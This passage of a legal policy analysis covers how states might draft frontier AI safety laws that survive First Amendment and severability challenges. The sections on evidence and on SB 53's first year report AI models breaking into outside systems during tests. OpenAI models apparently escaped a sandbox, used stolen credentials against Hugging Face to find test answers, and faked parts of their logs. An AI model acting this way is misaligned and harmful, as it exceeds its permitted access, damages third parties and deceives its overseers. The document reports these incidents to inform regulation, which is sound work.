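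The evidence on hacking is stronger. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

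These incidents support duties to test a model's hacking ability, log what it does and keep the means to shut it down. They also support a bar on release after a failed hacking test, because the danger came from the models' actions rather than from anything a reader learned. A court is likely to find the account credible, since a company seldom benefits from admitting such incidents. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported similar break-ins by Meta and Google models, so the state would not have to rely on one developer's mistakes.

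A challenger would argue that nobody died, that the models were following instructions to attack, and that the companies could fix the problem by configuring their tests properly. *Turner II* helps the state because Congress did not have to wait for the whole harm to occur. But Congress had evidence that cable systems had dropped stations in thousands of cases, while the state has only a handful of break-ins. The state would need an expert to explain how the abilities used in those break-ins could also shut down a hospital or a water system.

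The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, could provide a broader assessment. It notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. That supports the testing duty and shows that the industry already considers some precautions practical. The report also warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. The state could cite this to justify the sample bill's requirement to test a model "while offering" it, but a challenger could cite it against a release bar that depends on the tests.

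The duty to secure model weights needs separate evidence about theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways to attack the systems that hold them. A security specialist could testify about which of these attacks a developer can reasonably block. A court is unlikely to require much more evidence, because the duty restricts so little speech.

### Options the legislature should consider first

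A legislature should also record why milder measures would not be enough. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down Massachusetts's 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics. The state said other approaches had failed, but it had not seriously tried the less restrictive tools it already had or considered those used elsewhere. In *TikTok*, by contrast, federal officials had spent years negotiating with the company before Congress acted.

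A challenger can cite *McCullen* against any state that goes further than California, arguing that California manages with disclosure and the new state should try that first. The legislature can answer with evidence of problems that SB 53 leaves unsolved. For example, it could take testimony on whether any developer's model weights remain poorly protected under its published framework.

### Findings for the sample bill

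The findings might read:

> The legislature finds that:
>
> (1) In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests. Similar attacks on hospitals, water systems or power grids could kill many people.
>
> (2) A 2025 trial found no significant difference in laboratory success between beginners with and without AI models. Developers have since released more capable models. Testing is the best way to learn how much the newer models would help a person cause mass casualties.
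>
> (3) A person who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer may be unable to recover the copies.
>
> (4) Tests before release do not reveal every danger. Developers therefore need to keep testing, keep records and be able to shut a model down.
>
> (5) Models trained with the most computing power have generally been the first to show dangerous abilities.
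>
> (6) The legislature considered the following alternatives and found them inadequate:
>
> - Voluntary commitments, because a developer can abandon them.
> - Requiring developers only to publish and follow their own policies, because a developer can write weak ones.
> - Punishing people who misuse models, because prosecution comes after the harm and does not deter a model that acts by itself.
> - Damages alone, because no developer could pay for the harm from a pandemic.
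> - Testing by the state alone, because the state has few experts and no access to unreleased models.
> - Banning dangerous answers, because a ban would restrict more lawful speech and would not stop the theft of weights.
>
> (7) The purpose of this act is to prevent deaths, injuries and property damage, not to change the opinions that models express.

Finding (2) includes the evidence against the state because a challenger would produce it anyway. In *Turner II*, the Court accepted Congress's conclusion although the record also contained evidence for the opposite one. Admitting the uncertainty also gives the state a reason to require tests. But it makes the release clause harder to defend for models whose only danger is the advice they give. A cautious legislature could limit that clause to models that act by themselves, and extend it if a larger trial finds a clear effect. In *TikTok*,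 the Court repeated that a government does not have to address every part of a problem at once.

Finding (5) needs the most work. Heim and Koessler's argument that training compute tracks capability supports it, but Epoch AI's examples of gains in ability from little extra compute count against it. The sponsors should ask developers how much compute they used to train the models in the 2026 break-ins, because a threshold that didn't cover those models would be hard to defend.

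Before the governor signs the bill, the attorney general should have sworn statements ready from a security specialist, a biologist and someone who runs model tests. Each should cover a particular clause, as the State Department's affidavit did in *Humanitarian Law Project*. xAI sued Minnesota five days before the state's nudification ban took effect, which would leave little time to find experts.

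## Keeping the rest of the law alive when part of it falls

Even a bill with good findings can lose a clause in court. The sample bill now has clauses on security, testing, disclosure, purchasing, release and liability, and a judge could easily uphold some and block others. How much of the law survives depends on the kind of challenge the developer brings and on whether the judge can remove one part without disabling the rest.

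### Facial and as-applied challenges

In an as-applied challenge, the challenger argues that a law is invalid in one application. If a developer proved that a disclosure duty could not constitutionally cover its unreleased models, the duty would still cover its public ones, and other developers would still have to comply. In a facial challenge, the challenger argues that the law is invalid in all or a large share of its applications. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which limited court orders protecting people outside a lawsuit, even a facial win may formally protect only the plaintiffs, though every other developer can then sue and cite the ruling.

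Normally, a facial challenger must show that a law has no valid applications, or almost none. The test is easier to meet in speech cases. Kagan (2024), in *Moody v. NetChoice*, explained that a court must first work out everything the law covers, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment and whether they substantially outweigh the valid ones.

*Moody* concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how online platforms could remove or demote posts. The two states and NetChoice, the platforms' trade association, had argued mostly about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The justices asked whether the laws also governed how Gmail filters email, how Etsy displays reviews or how Uber runs. The lower courts had not examined this, so the Supreme Court set aside both rulings, even though it thought the Texas law would probably fail as applied to the News Feed. EPIC, which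 has filed briefs defending California's social media rules, calls the challenger's task "a dizzying burden".

This test helps laws that have many applications unrelated to speech. The sample bill's testing duty covers models that fly drones, find flaws in software, or answer questions. If only the last application burdens speech, a facial challenge will probably fail. The original one-clause bill has no such protection, because the state could enforce it only by punishing a developer for what a model told someone.

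*Moody* is less useful for defending a frontier AI law than a law covering the whole internet. Courts often weigh each provision separately, so valid applications of a security clause may not help save a disclosure clause. A challenger could also describe everything a frontier AI law covers if it applied only to the models of ten companies, whereas NetChoice could not describe every website that California's law reached.

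### California's feed law

The litigation over California's SB 976 shows how much the form of a challenge can matter. Unless a parent consents, the 2024 law bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", which select posts using information about the user. It also sets default settings for minors' accounts and will require companies to check users' ages starting January 1, 2027.

NetChoice challenged the law both on its face and as applied to its members. At the end of 2024, Judge Edward Davila blocked the law's limits on notifications and its requirement that services report how many minors used them, but he left the feed restrictions in place. The Ninth Circuit then paused the whole law during NetChoice's appeal.

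In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided on September 9, 2025, Nelson (2025) wrote that NetChoice could not bring its members' as-applied claims about feeds because a court would have to examine each company's algorithm. NetChoice had more than 100 members, but it named only six platforms that the law might cover and gave detailed evidence about three. Its facial claim failed for a similar reason, as it had not shown which other sites the law covered or how their feeds worked.

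NetChoice did win on one rule, which stopped platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had received. That rule applied the same way to every covered company, so the court could judge it without studying each one. The court blocked the rule as content-based and left the feed restrictions and private-account default in force. It also refused to rule on age checks, because the state had not yet written the regulations.

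Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own suits with evidence about their own feeds. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, issued on August 5, 2026, Davila (2026) refused to block the feed restrictions. He accepted that companies express themselves when they remove hate speech, because they are judging it to be bad. But he found no such judgment in a feed that shows cat videos to someone who has watched cat videos. He called such a feed "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests. He also noted that minors could still search for anything. The companies appealed, and later that month the court refused to block the law during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

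NetChoice's defeat in 2025 therefore left the constitutional question open and gave the state almost another year before a court considered the companies' evidence. An AI developer could avoid NetChoice's standing problem by suing on its own behalf, as xAI has done in California, Colorado and Minnesota.

Davila's reasoning also partly supports Salib's view that a machine's output can lack a human speaker. But a developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests is judging what is acceptable, which is closer to the content moderation that Davila treated as expression.

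### How a court separates the valid parts

After finding a provision invalid, a court decides whether the others can stay in force, a question called severability. For federal statutes, courts strongly presume that Congress would want to keep the rest. They usually follow a severability clause if the statute has one. Otherwise they ask whether the remaining provisions can work as a law, and whether it is evident that Congress would not have enacted them without the invalid one.

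State law decides whether a state statute is severable, even in federal court. California's test has three parts:

- **Grammar.** A judge must be able to remove the invalid words and leave text that still makes sense.
- **Function.** The remaining provisions must work without the missing part.
- **Legislative intent.** The legislature must have been willing to pass what is left. The question is whether it would have preferred that part to nothing, not whether it would have preferred the whole.

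A severability clause creates a presumption in the state's favor, but its presence or absence is not conclusive. The rule on like counts in SB 976 easily passed all three parts of the test because it had its own paragraph, no other rule depended on it, and the law had a severability clause covering both provisions and applications.

Severing applications, which means blocking a provision only in some cases, matters when the provision is valid for some models and invalid for others. Courts are more willing to do this if the text already separates the two groups. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court removed the words "or indecent" from a federal ban on sending "obscene or indecent" material to minors online. It refused to save other parts of the law by adding limits that Congress had not written.

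The sample bill's release clause applies if a model "can cause mass casualties or materially help a person do so". A judge who thought the state could not block a model because it gives advice could strike the words after "casualties". The clause would still cover a model that can attack a water system by itself.

### How an exemption can backfire

Legislators often add exemptions to win votes or spare a sympathetic group, but an exemption can expose the whole law to challenge, as it did in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). In 1991 Congress banned most robocalls to cell phones. In 2015 it exempted calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. Political groups that wanted to make robocalls argued that the exemption favored debt-collection calls over political ones, and that the whole ban was therefore unconstitutional.

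Six justices agreed that the exemption violated the First Amendment, but seven concluded that the right remedy was to remove it and keep the ban. The political groups still could not make their calls, and now neither could the debt collectors Congress had wanted to help. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Clarence Thomas objected that this remedy gave the successful challengers no relief and restricted more speech.

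If a legislature exempted models "designed for journalism" from the sample bill's testing duty, a court might find the exemption content-based and strike it down, leaving news organizations with a duty that legislators had promised to spare them. Or the court might decide that the legislature would never have passed the duty without the exemption, and strike down both. The Court had an easier choice in *Barr* because the ban had existed for 24 years without the exemption, a history that a new AI law would lack.

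Colorado's original AI Act had a similar weakness. If xAI had won its challenge to the exemption for systems that increase diversity, a court could have struck the exemption and kept the duty to prevent discrimination. Developers of those systems would then have faced liability that the legislature had tried to rule out.

An exemption can also expose the whole law to strict scrutiny. SB 976 exempts sites where users interact only through commercial transactions or consumer reviews. NetChoice argued that this exemption made the entire act content-based. The Ninth Circuit disagreed but called the issue "a close question".

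Drafters can avoid much of this trouble by using a neutral definition, such as a compute threshold, instead of a broad duty with subject-based exceptions. If an exemption is politically necessary, it should have its own sentence, and the bill should state whether the duty remains in force if a court strikes down the exemption.

### Two unresolved severability disputes

In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit allowed California to require companies to report their direct emissions and purchased energy but blocked the rule on supply-chain emissions. It did not decide whether the first requirement could stand without the second. At oral argument in January, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen had asked whether the trial court should consider that question, and the state's lawyer agreed that it would be appropriate, according to Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate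 Disclosure Laws*.

Morrison Foerster notes that California will probably lose the power to enforce any of SB 253, including the valid duties, if the trial court finds that the supply-chain rule is not severable. Companies' first reports under those duties were due on November 10, 2026, the day after the ruling.

The state has a good argument under California's test. Supply-chain reports were not due until 2027, so the legislature expected the other reports to work without them for a year. The challengers could reply that the supply chain accounts for most of many companies' emissions, and that legislators would not have wanted a law that left those emissions out. But under the test, it matters only whether legislators would have preferred a smaller law to none.

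The children's design code shows how long such a dispute can last. California passed the code in 2022, and a trial judge blocked all of it in 2023. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit agreed that the state could not require reports on risks to children. It also blocked a clause giving companies 90 days to fix a violation before the state could penalize them. *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026) explains that this clause referred to the reports, and the court found that it could not be grammatically separated from them. The court sent the rest of the code back to the trial judge.

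She blocked the whole code again, partly because it had lost the 90-day clause that protected companies. Earlier versions of the bill had no such clause or gave companies only 45 days, and the legislature passed the bill only after the period became 90 days. She concluded that the clause might have been critical to the bill's passage.

On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit set aside most of that order. Smith (2026), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (not the SB 976 case), wrote that the judge had read too much into the sequence of events. The same amendments had changed several other provisions, including one that exempted broadband services. The code's statement of purpose also suggested that the legislature wanted to protect children whether or not companies got a grace period. The court still did not decide whether the rest could stand, and sent the case back a second time.

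It also kept five rules on data use and manipulative design blocked because they were too vague. All five relied on undefined terms such as "materially detrimental" or the "best interests of children", so a company could not tell whether lost sleep or hurt feelings counted as harm. The sample bill also uses "materially", and a definition would make the clause safer, but the word there refers to help in causing mass casualties, which is much easier to recognize.

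Holland & Knight (2026) warned after the ruling that the code might stay unenforceable for some time because the state had agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round of the litigation. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California’s Kids Code Once Again* argues that the parts that would have had an effect can no longer be enforced. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief supporting the code, is more hopeful in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* about what legislators can learn from the rulings. Techdirt's and Johnson's views are both reasonable, since the state avoided a ruling against the whole code but lost several of the code's main duties.

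### If a court strikes the sample bill's disclosure clause

The sample bill could easily have the same problem as the children's code. Suppose its release clause read:

> A developer shall not offer a model to the public unless the test report it has published under this act shows that the model's safeguards are effective.

A court then strikes the duty to publish test reports. Read literally, the release clause now bans every new model, because no developer can show a report published under the act. A judge would probably block the release clause too, since the state can't plausibly have wanted that result. The challenger would next argue that legislators never meant to pass a safety law that couldn't stop a dangerous release, so the security and testing clauses should also fall. The state should win that argument under California's test, but that might take years.

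The actual release clause has a milder version of this flaw. Until the state AI office adopts standards, it measures a model's safeguards against "the developer's own published policy". The duty to have such a policy is in the disclosure clause, so both could disappear together. A safer draft would separate them:

> (a) A developer shall record the result of each test this act requires and adopt a written policy on the safeguards a model needs before release.
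>
> (b) If a test shows that a model can cause mass casualties or materially help a person do so, the developer shall not offer the model to the public until its safeguards meet the office's standards. Until the office adopts standards, the safeguards must meet the developer's own written policy.
>
> (c) A developer shall publish the date, method and result of each test. While a court order prevents the state from enforcing this duty against a developer, that developer shall instead send the same information in confidence to the state's emergency services office.
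>
> (d) If any provision or application of this act is invalid, the others remain in force. The legislature would have enacted the security and testing duties without any other part of this act.

The second sentence of paragraph (c) is a fallback clause, which imposes a milder duty if a court blocks the main one. The table compares the two drafts after a court strikes down the duty to publish.

| Clause | If release depends on the published report | If each clause stands alone, with a fallback |
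|---|---|---|
| Security | Probably survives, after a dispute over severability | Survives |
| Testing | Probably survives, after a dispute over severability | Survives |
| Disclosure | Nothing left | Results go to the state in confidence |
| Release | Probably falls | Survives unless it has a First Amendment problem of its own |

Under the first draft, a developer could find that its model helps people build weapons, keep the result private and release the model anyway. Under the second, the public would lose information, but the state would still learn of the result and could enforce the ban on release.

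The words "while a court order prevents" make the fallback apply during a preliminary injunction, when most of these disputes take place. If it applied only after a final judgment, the state might receive no reports for years. The wording also restores the duty to publish if the state wins on appeal. If the order protects only one developer, the others must keep publishing.

Confidential reports are still compelled speech, so the fallback helps only if the court objected to publication and not to the demand for information. If the court blocks the fallback too, the state still has paragraph (a), and investigators can seek the developer's records when they suspect a violation.

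A fallback may also make the main clause harder to defend, because the challenger can argue that the legislature has admitted a less restrictive rule would work. The state needs findings that explain what publication adds to confidential reporting, such as letting outside researchers spot badly designed tests. If it can't show such a benefit, it should require only confidential reports from the start.

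### Whether severability clauses encourage careless laws

Critics argue that severability clauses let legislators pass whatever they like and leave judges to remove the unconstitutional parts. Companies may censor themselves before the courts rule. The Supreme Court shares some of this concern. In *Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood* (2006), it preferred to block only the invalid applications of a law, but it repeated an old warning against writing overly broad laws and leaving courts to decide to whom they can apply.

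A severability clause doesn't protect the provision that a court strikes. The state still has to spend money defending an overbroad provision, and it may have to pay the challenger's lawyers if it loses a final judgment. The ruling can also become a precedent against better laws, as Sokhansanj and Arnold warn. The sample bill uses severability to limit the damage from an unsettled area of law. Severability would be a poor reason to restore the original ban on dangerous answers, which a drafter can already see is vulnerable.

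The other complaint is that partial invalidation can leave a law that nobody voted for, as happened in California. In 2011 the state passed two related bills, one abolishing about 400 local redevelopment agencies and one letting an agency survive if it made certain payments. The agencies' association challenged both. In *California Redevelopment Association v. Matosantos*, the state supreme court struck down the second and upheld the first, so all the agencies had to close.

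Striking down the whole law would also discard valid provisions that legislators voted for. A fallback clause at least lets them vote on the replacement along with the original provision. They can also write an inseverability clause, which makes one provision invalid if another is struck down.

Two provisions should fall together when one is offered in exchange for the other. Illinois's SB 3444 would shield developers from some lawsuits over disasters if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If a court struck down only the publication condition, developers might keep the shield and give the public nothing in return. The bill should say that the shield ends if the condition is struck down.

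The same danger arises on a larger scale when Congress replaces state laws with federal duties, as Anthropic's draft would. A court could strike the federal duties and leave the ban on state laws in force, so neither level of government could require anything. A federal bill can prevent this by letting state laws apply again if a court blocks the federal duties that replaced them.

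## What protection against catastrophe each design gives up

Severability can keep the valid parts of a law in force, but those parts may not cover the way a catastrophe happens. A legislature therefore needs to compare designs by the share of possible routes to catastrophe each one covers, as well as by their chances in court.

### Six paths to a catastrophe

Frontier AI laws are mainly concerned with six paths:

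1. A user gets help with a weapon from a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls.
2. A developer releases a dangerous model's weights for anyone to download.
3. Someone steals the weights.
4. A model causes harm while only the company that built it is using it.
5. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, attacks other people's computer systems.
6. A model that is below the compute threshold, or made abroad, does any of these things.

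The table shows what the original one-clause ban on weapons instructions, and each later clause by itself, would do about each path if courts upheld it. The conduct duties are to secure, test and log a model and to be able to shut it down. The agency standards include both the standards in the release clause and its 14-day stop order.

"Prevents" means the law requires a step that should make the harm less likely. "Reveals" means someone learns about the danger but nobody has to act on it. "Punishes" means the law acts only after the harm.

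| Path | Original ban | Conduct duties | Disclosure | Purchasing terms | Agency standards | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help from a hosted model | Prevents | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals, if the state buys the model | Prevents | Punishes |
| Open release | Prevents some | Reveals | Reveals | Misses | Prevents some | Punishes |
| Theft | Misses | Prevents | Reveals the security policy | Prevents, if the state buys the model | Misses | Punishes |
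| Internal use | Misses | Misses | Reveals some | Misses | Misses | Punishes |
| Attack by an agent | Misses | Prevents some | Reveals some | Reveals, if the state buys the model | Prevents some | Punishes |
| Small or foreign model | Prevents some | Misses | Misses | Reveals, if the state buys the model | Misses | Misses |

The original ban works best against the route to catastrophe it was written for, although to survive a First Amendment challenge it would probably need a court to accept something like Salib's view that AI outputs are not protected speech. It does nothing about theft, internal use or hacking. But it has no compute threshold, so unlike the redrafted bill, it covers a small model that explains how to culture anthrax.

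Under the conduct duties, the developer must test for the danger of weapons help but does not have to fix it. The release clause fills that gap, but it carries a higher First Amendment risk.

For open release, the table assumes that the shutdown duty covers only the copies a developer controls. The bill should say so, because read literally, the duty would ban every open release by a covered developer, since nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. A court would see that as a much heavier burden on distribution than a security rule. The release clause helps only if the agency's standards cover whether a model's safeguards still work after users modify it, because a model that refuses dangerous requests at release may stop refusing after a little retraining.

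When a model is stolen, the liability clause applies based on what the developer knew about the model's abilities, not on how the attacker got it. A company with excellent security could therefore be liable because it had tested the model and knew what it could do, which adds to the incentive not to test. The clause also covers only mass-casualty incidents, so a developer would owe nothing under it for most break-ins.

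The conduct duties miss internal use because of a drafting mistake. They apply "before and while offering a model", but a company may use a model for months, or indefinitely, without offering it to anyone. SB 53 covers internal use better because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments.

The duties prevent only some attacks by agents. A shutdown control and good logs should limit the damage, but the 2026 break-ins happened during testing, which the bill requires. A law that requires companies to test a model's hacking ability should also require them to contain the model during the tests.

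Purchasing terms can cover models that the other clauses miss, because a state may set terms for any product it buys. But the sample bill's purchasing clause uses the word "developer", which the bill defines with a compute threshold. The clause should refer instead to the company that trained the model, whatever its size.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The last path matters a great deal if small or foreign models are nearly as capable as the ones the law covers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared public releases on a general capability index. On December 3, 2026, the best model with downloadable weights was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models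 could be further behind what companies use internally.

The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months for two slightly older open models. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

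These figures show a limit to what any rule about hosted models can achieve. Even if a state stops every covered developer from helping people attack hospitals, an attacker can download a model with similar skills about half a year later if the pattern holds. The delay still helps, because hospitals can use the time to repair their systems.

An older model can also be dangerous. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Developers of open models may also add few safeguards. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

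A duty to secure model weights is among the easiest duties to defend in court, and it protects whatever lead closed models still have over open-weight ones. Lawfare published a newsletter in June 2026 arguing that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Anthropic's Mythos model "moot". That goes too far if a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare. It also leaves out theft, which would give an attacker the newest model immediately.

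### SB 53's first year

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and there is little public evidence about its effects. Anthropic posted a framework in December 2025, before the duty to publish one took effect. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on August 10, 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the news site Mission Local. California's emergency services office has until January 1, 2027 to start publishing yearly summaries of reported incidents, without company names, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

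The law's first big test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what happened:

1. OpenAI switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. It confined them to an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software.
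2. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.
3. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and broke in with stolen credentials.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. According to Mission Local, a later investigation by the nonprofit METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had faked parts of their activity logs.

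SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack to the state. Under the law, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and nobody had died or been injured. An official from the emergency services office said at the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

KQED also points to the law's exclusion for safety tests, but that exclusion applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. The state could therefore have argued that the faked logs were reportable deception, but it would also have had to show that they revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

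The emergency services office told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reason to exclude an employee's stolen laptop, but a weaker one for excluding a model that escaped its test environment and broke into another company. A regulator could learn more about the risk of losing control from that incident than from almost any other.

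California does not appear to have penalized anyone under SB 53. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Alabama has no frontier AI law, yet its attorney general had already issued a subpoena over the same hack (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). General investigative powers can therefore help a state after an incident becomes public, but they do not require companies to disclose incidents.

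The sample bill would have done no better, because it has no duty to report incidents. Two changes would close that gap and the one for internal use:

> (a) A developer's duties to secure, test and log a model, and to be able to shut it down, apply before and while the developer uses or offers it. The developer shall contain the model during tests.
>
> (b) A developer shall report to the state's emergency services office, in confidence and within 15 days, any theft of its model's weights and any case in which its model breaks into another person's computer system. This duty applies even if the incident happens during a test or injures nobody.

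The words "uses or offers" would change the table's entry for internal use from "misses" to "prevents some". Paragraph (b) carries little First Amendment risk because it covers only confidential reports of facts about the developer's own model. Its main drawback is that a small state office may receive many reports of minor incidents.

### What California dropped after SB 1047

Several of SB 53's gaps come from the compromise that followed Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The table compares the bills' main duties. Its last column applies the analysis from earlier sections, since no court has ruled on either bill.

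| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | First Amendment risk of the SB 1047 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing disasters | Reasonable care against critical harm | Follow the company's own framework | High for a model that gives advice, lower for one that acts |
| Shutdown | Required | Not required | Low |
| Outside audits | Required every year | The company describes its use of outside assessors | Low |
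| Weight theft | Report it | Report it only if someone dies or is injured | Low |
| Lawsuits by the attorney general | Could cover harm and threats to public safety | Cover missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and broken frameworks | Depends on how the model caused the harm |
| Sellers of computing power | Check the identity and goals of large customers | No duty | Low to moderate |

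The entries on theft, lawsuits and computing customers are based on Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?*, which describes an earlier version of SB 1047.

The audit might have mattered most in 2026. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand the auditor's unredacted report, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack instead needed OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let them study only 18 days, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but the law might not have prevented it, because a yearly audit could easily have missed a flaw that nobody knew about.

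The First Amendment explains little of this retreat. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 focused on only the largest and most expensive models, though critics did call the bill censorship. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology companies' lobbying also weakened SB 53, and in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of workers its whistleblower rules protect.

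New York took a similar course. The version of the RAISE Act its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, the Carnegie Endowment reported at the time, but the later amendments followed California's approach.

Legislators have since restored some of what they dropped. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that create a state-recognized framework for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

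### Should lawmakers settle for less?

Supporters of modest laws argue that a weaker law in force protects people better than a stronger one that a judge has blocked. California's design code for children supports their argument, because it lost several of its main duties after years in court. WilmerHale reports that Governor Newsom signed a bill to replace the code in September 2026. The replacement is stricter, so California is taking the legal risk again.

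A modest law can also help legislators write a better one later. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) makes a related argument for SB 53. Legislators may write ineffective rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious danger if they wait. A law that makes companies disclose evidence can help the next legislature choose, and that evidence would also help the state in court.

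A broad ruling for xAI in the training-data case could harm other laws, such as SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Lawsuits also cause disruption before either side wins. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could make AI laws stop and start unpredictably while models become more dangerous. He still expects the courts to favor California.

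The xAI case also shows that even a modest law can be challenged, since the company sued over one that requires only a high-level summary. A legislature that drops useful duties to avoid a lawsuit may lose the protection those duties provide and still face the lawsuit.

Critics worry that disclosure laws create a false sense of safety. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that a developer could find a catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. ARI adds that the law has no regular way to check whether companies keep their promises, and that a company could promise to do "essentially nothing". ARI still considers SB 53 a good first step for a state, because California can amend its laws much more easily than Congress can.

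According to a Future of Life Institute index cited by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework this way if it publishes its reasons.

Stronger laws can also create false comfort. Newsom warned in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. The open-weight figures support part of his concern. But SB 53 also uses a compute threshold, and it requires less of companies above that threshold than SB 1047 would have.

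The critics' strongest argument is that lawmakers concede too much before any court has ruled. SB 1047 never reached a judge, and most of the duties missing from SB 53 concern conduct or plain facts. A legislature may have good reasons, such as cost, to leave out audits or shutdown controls, but fear of the First Amendment is not a strong one. Supporters of modest laws have the better argument about rules that depend on a model's answers, because there the state must choose between more coverage and a better chance in court.

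### When a stronger law is worth the risk

A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, shows what that choice depends on. Suppose that without any law, AI catastrophes would cause 100 units of expected harm over the next five years.

A narrow law that requires disclosure and basic security has a 90% chance of staying in force. If it does, it prevents 20 units of harm, so its expected benefit is 0.9 × 20 = 18 units.

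A strong law has the same duties and also bars the release of models that fail a safety test. It prevents 50 units if all of it survives, which has probability *p*. If a loss in court would destroy the whole law, its expected benefit is 50 × *p*. The strong law is better when 50 × *p* is more than 18, which means *p* is above 36%.

Three changes make the example more realistic:

- **Precedent.** Suppose that each loss in court costs 10 units because the ruling weakens other laws. The narrow law is then worth 18 − (0.1 × 10) = 17 units, and the strong law is worth 50*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 60*p* − 10. The strong law is better only if *p* is above 45%.
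- **Severability.** Suppose also that the release bar is a separate clause, and that if it falls, the other duties have an 80% chance of surviving. The strong law is then worth 50*p* + (1 − *p*)(0.8 × 20 − 10) = 44*p* + 6. It is better if *p* is above 25%.
- **False comfort.** Suppose, finally, that disclosure and security duties prevent only 15 units when they are in force alone, because people relax. The narrow law is worth (0.9 × 15) − 1 = 12.5 units. The strong law is worth 50*p* + (1 − *p*)(0.8 × 15 − 10) = 48*p* + 2, and is better if *p* is above about 22%.

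The table adds these assumptions one at a time and shows the result if *p* is 30%.

| Assumptions | Narrow law | Strong law | Better choice at 30% | Strong law wins if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loss destroys the strong law | 18 | 15 | Narrow | 36% |
| A loss also weakens other laws | 17 | 8 | Narrow | 45% |
| The other duties can survive | 17 | 19.2 | Strong | 25% |
| Disclosure also creates false comfort | 12.5 | 16.4 | Strong | 22% |

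At 30%, the answer reverses if the legislature makes the release bar severable. The drafter controls severability, but not how a judge views model outputs or how the public reacts to a disclosure law.

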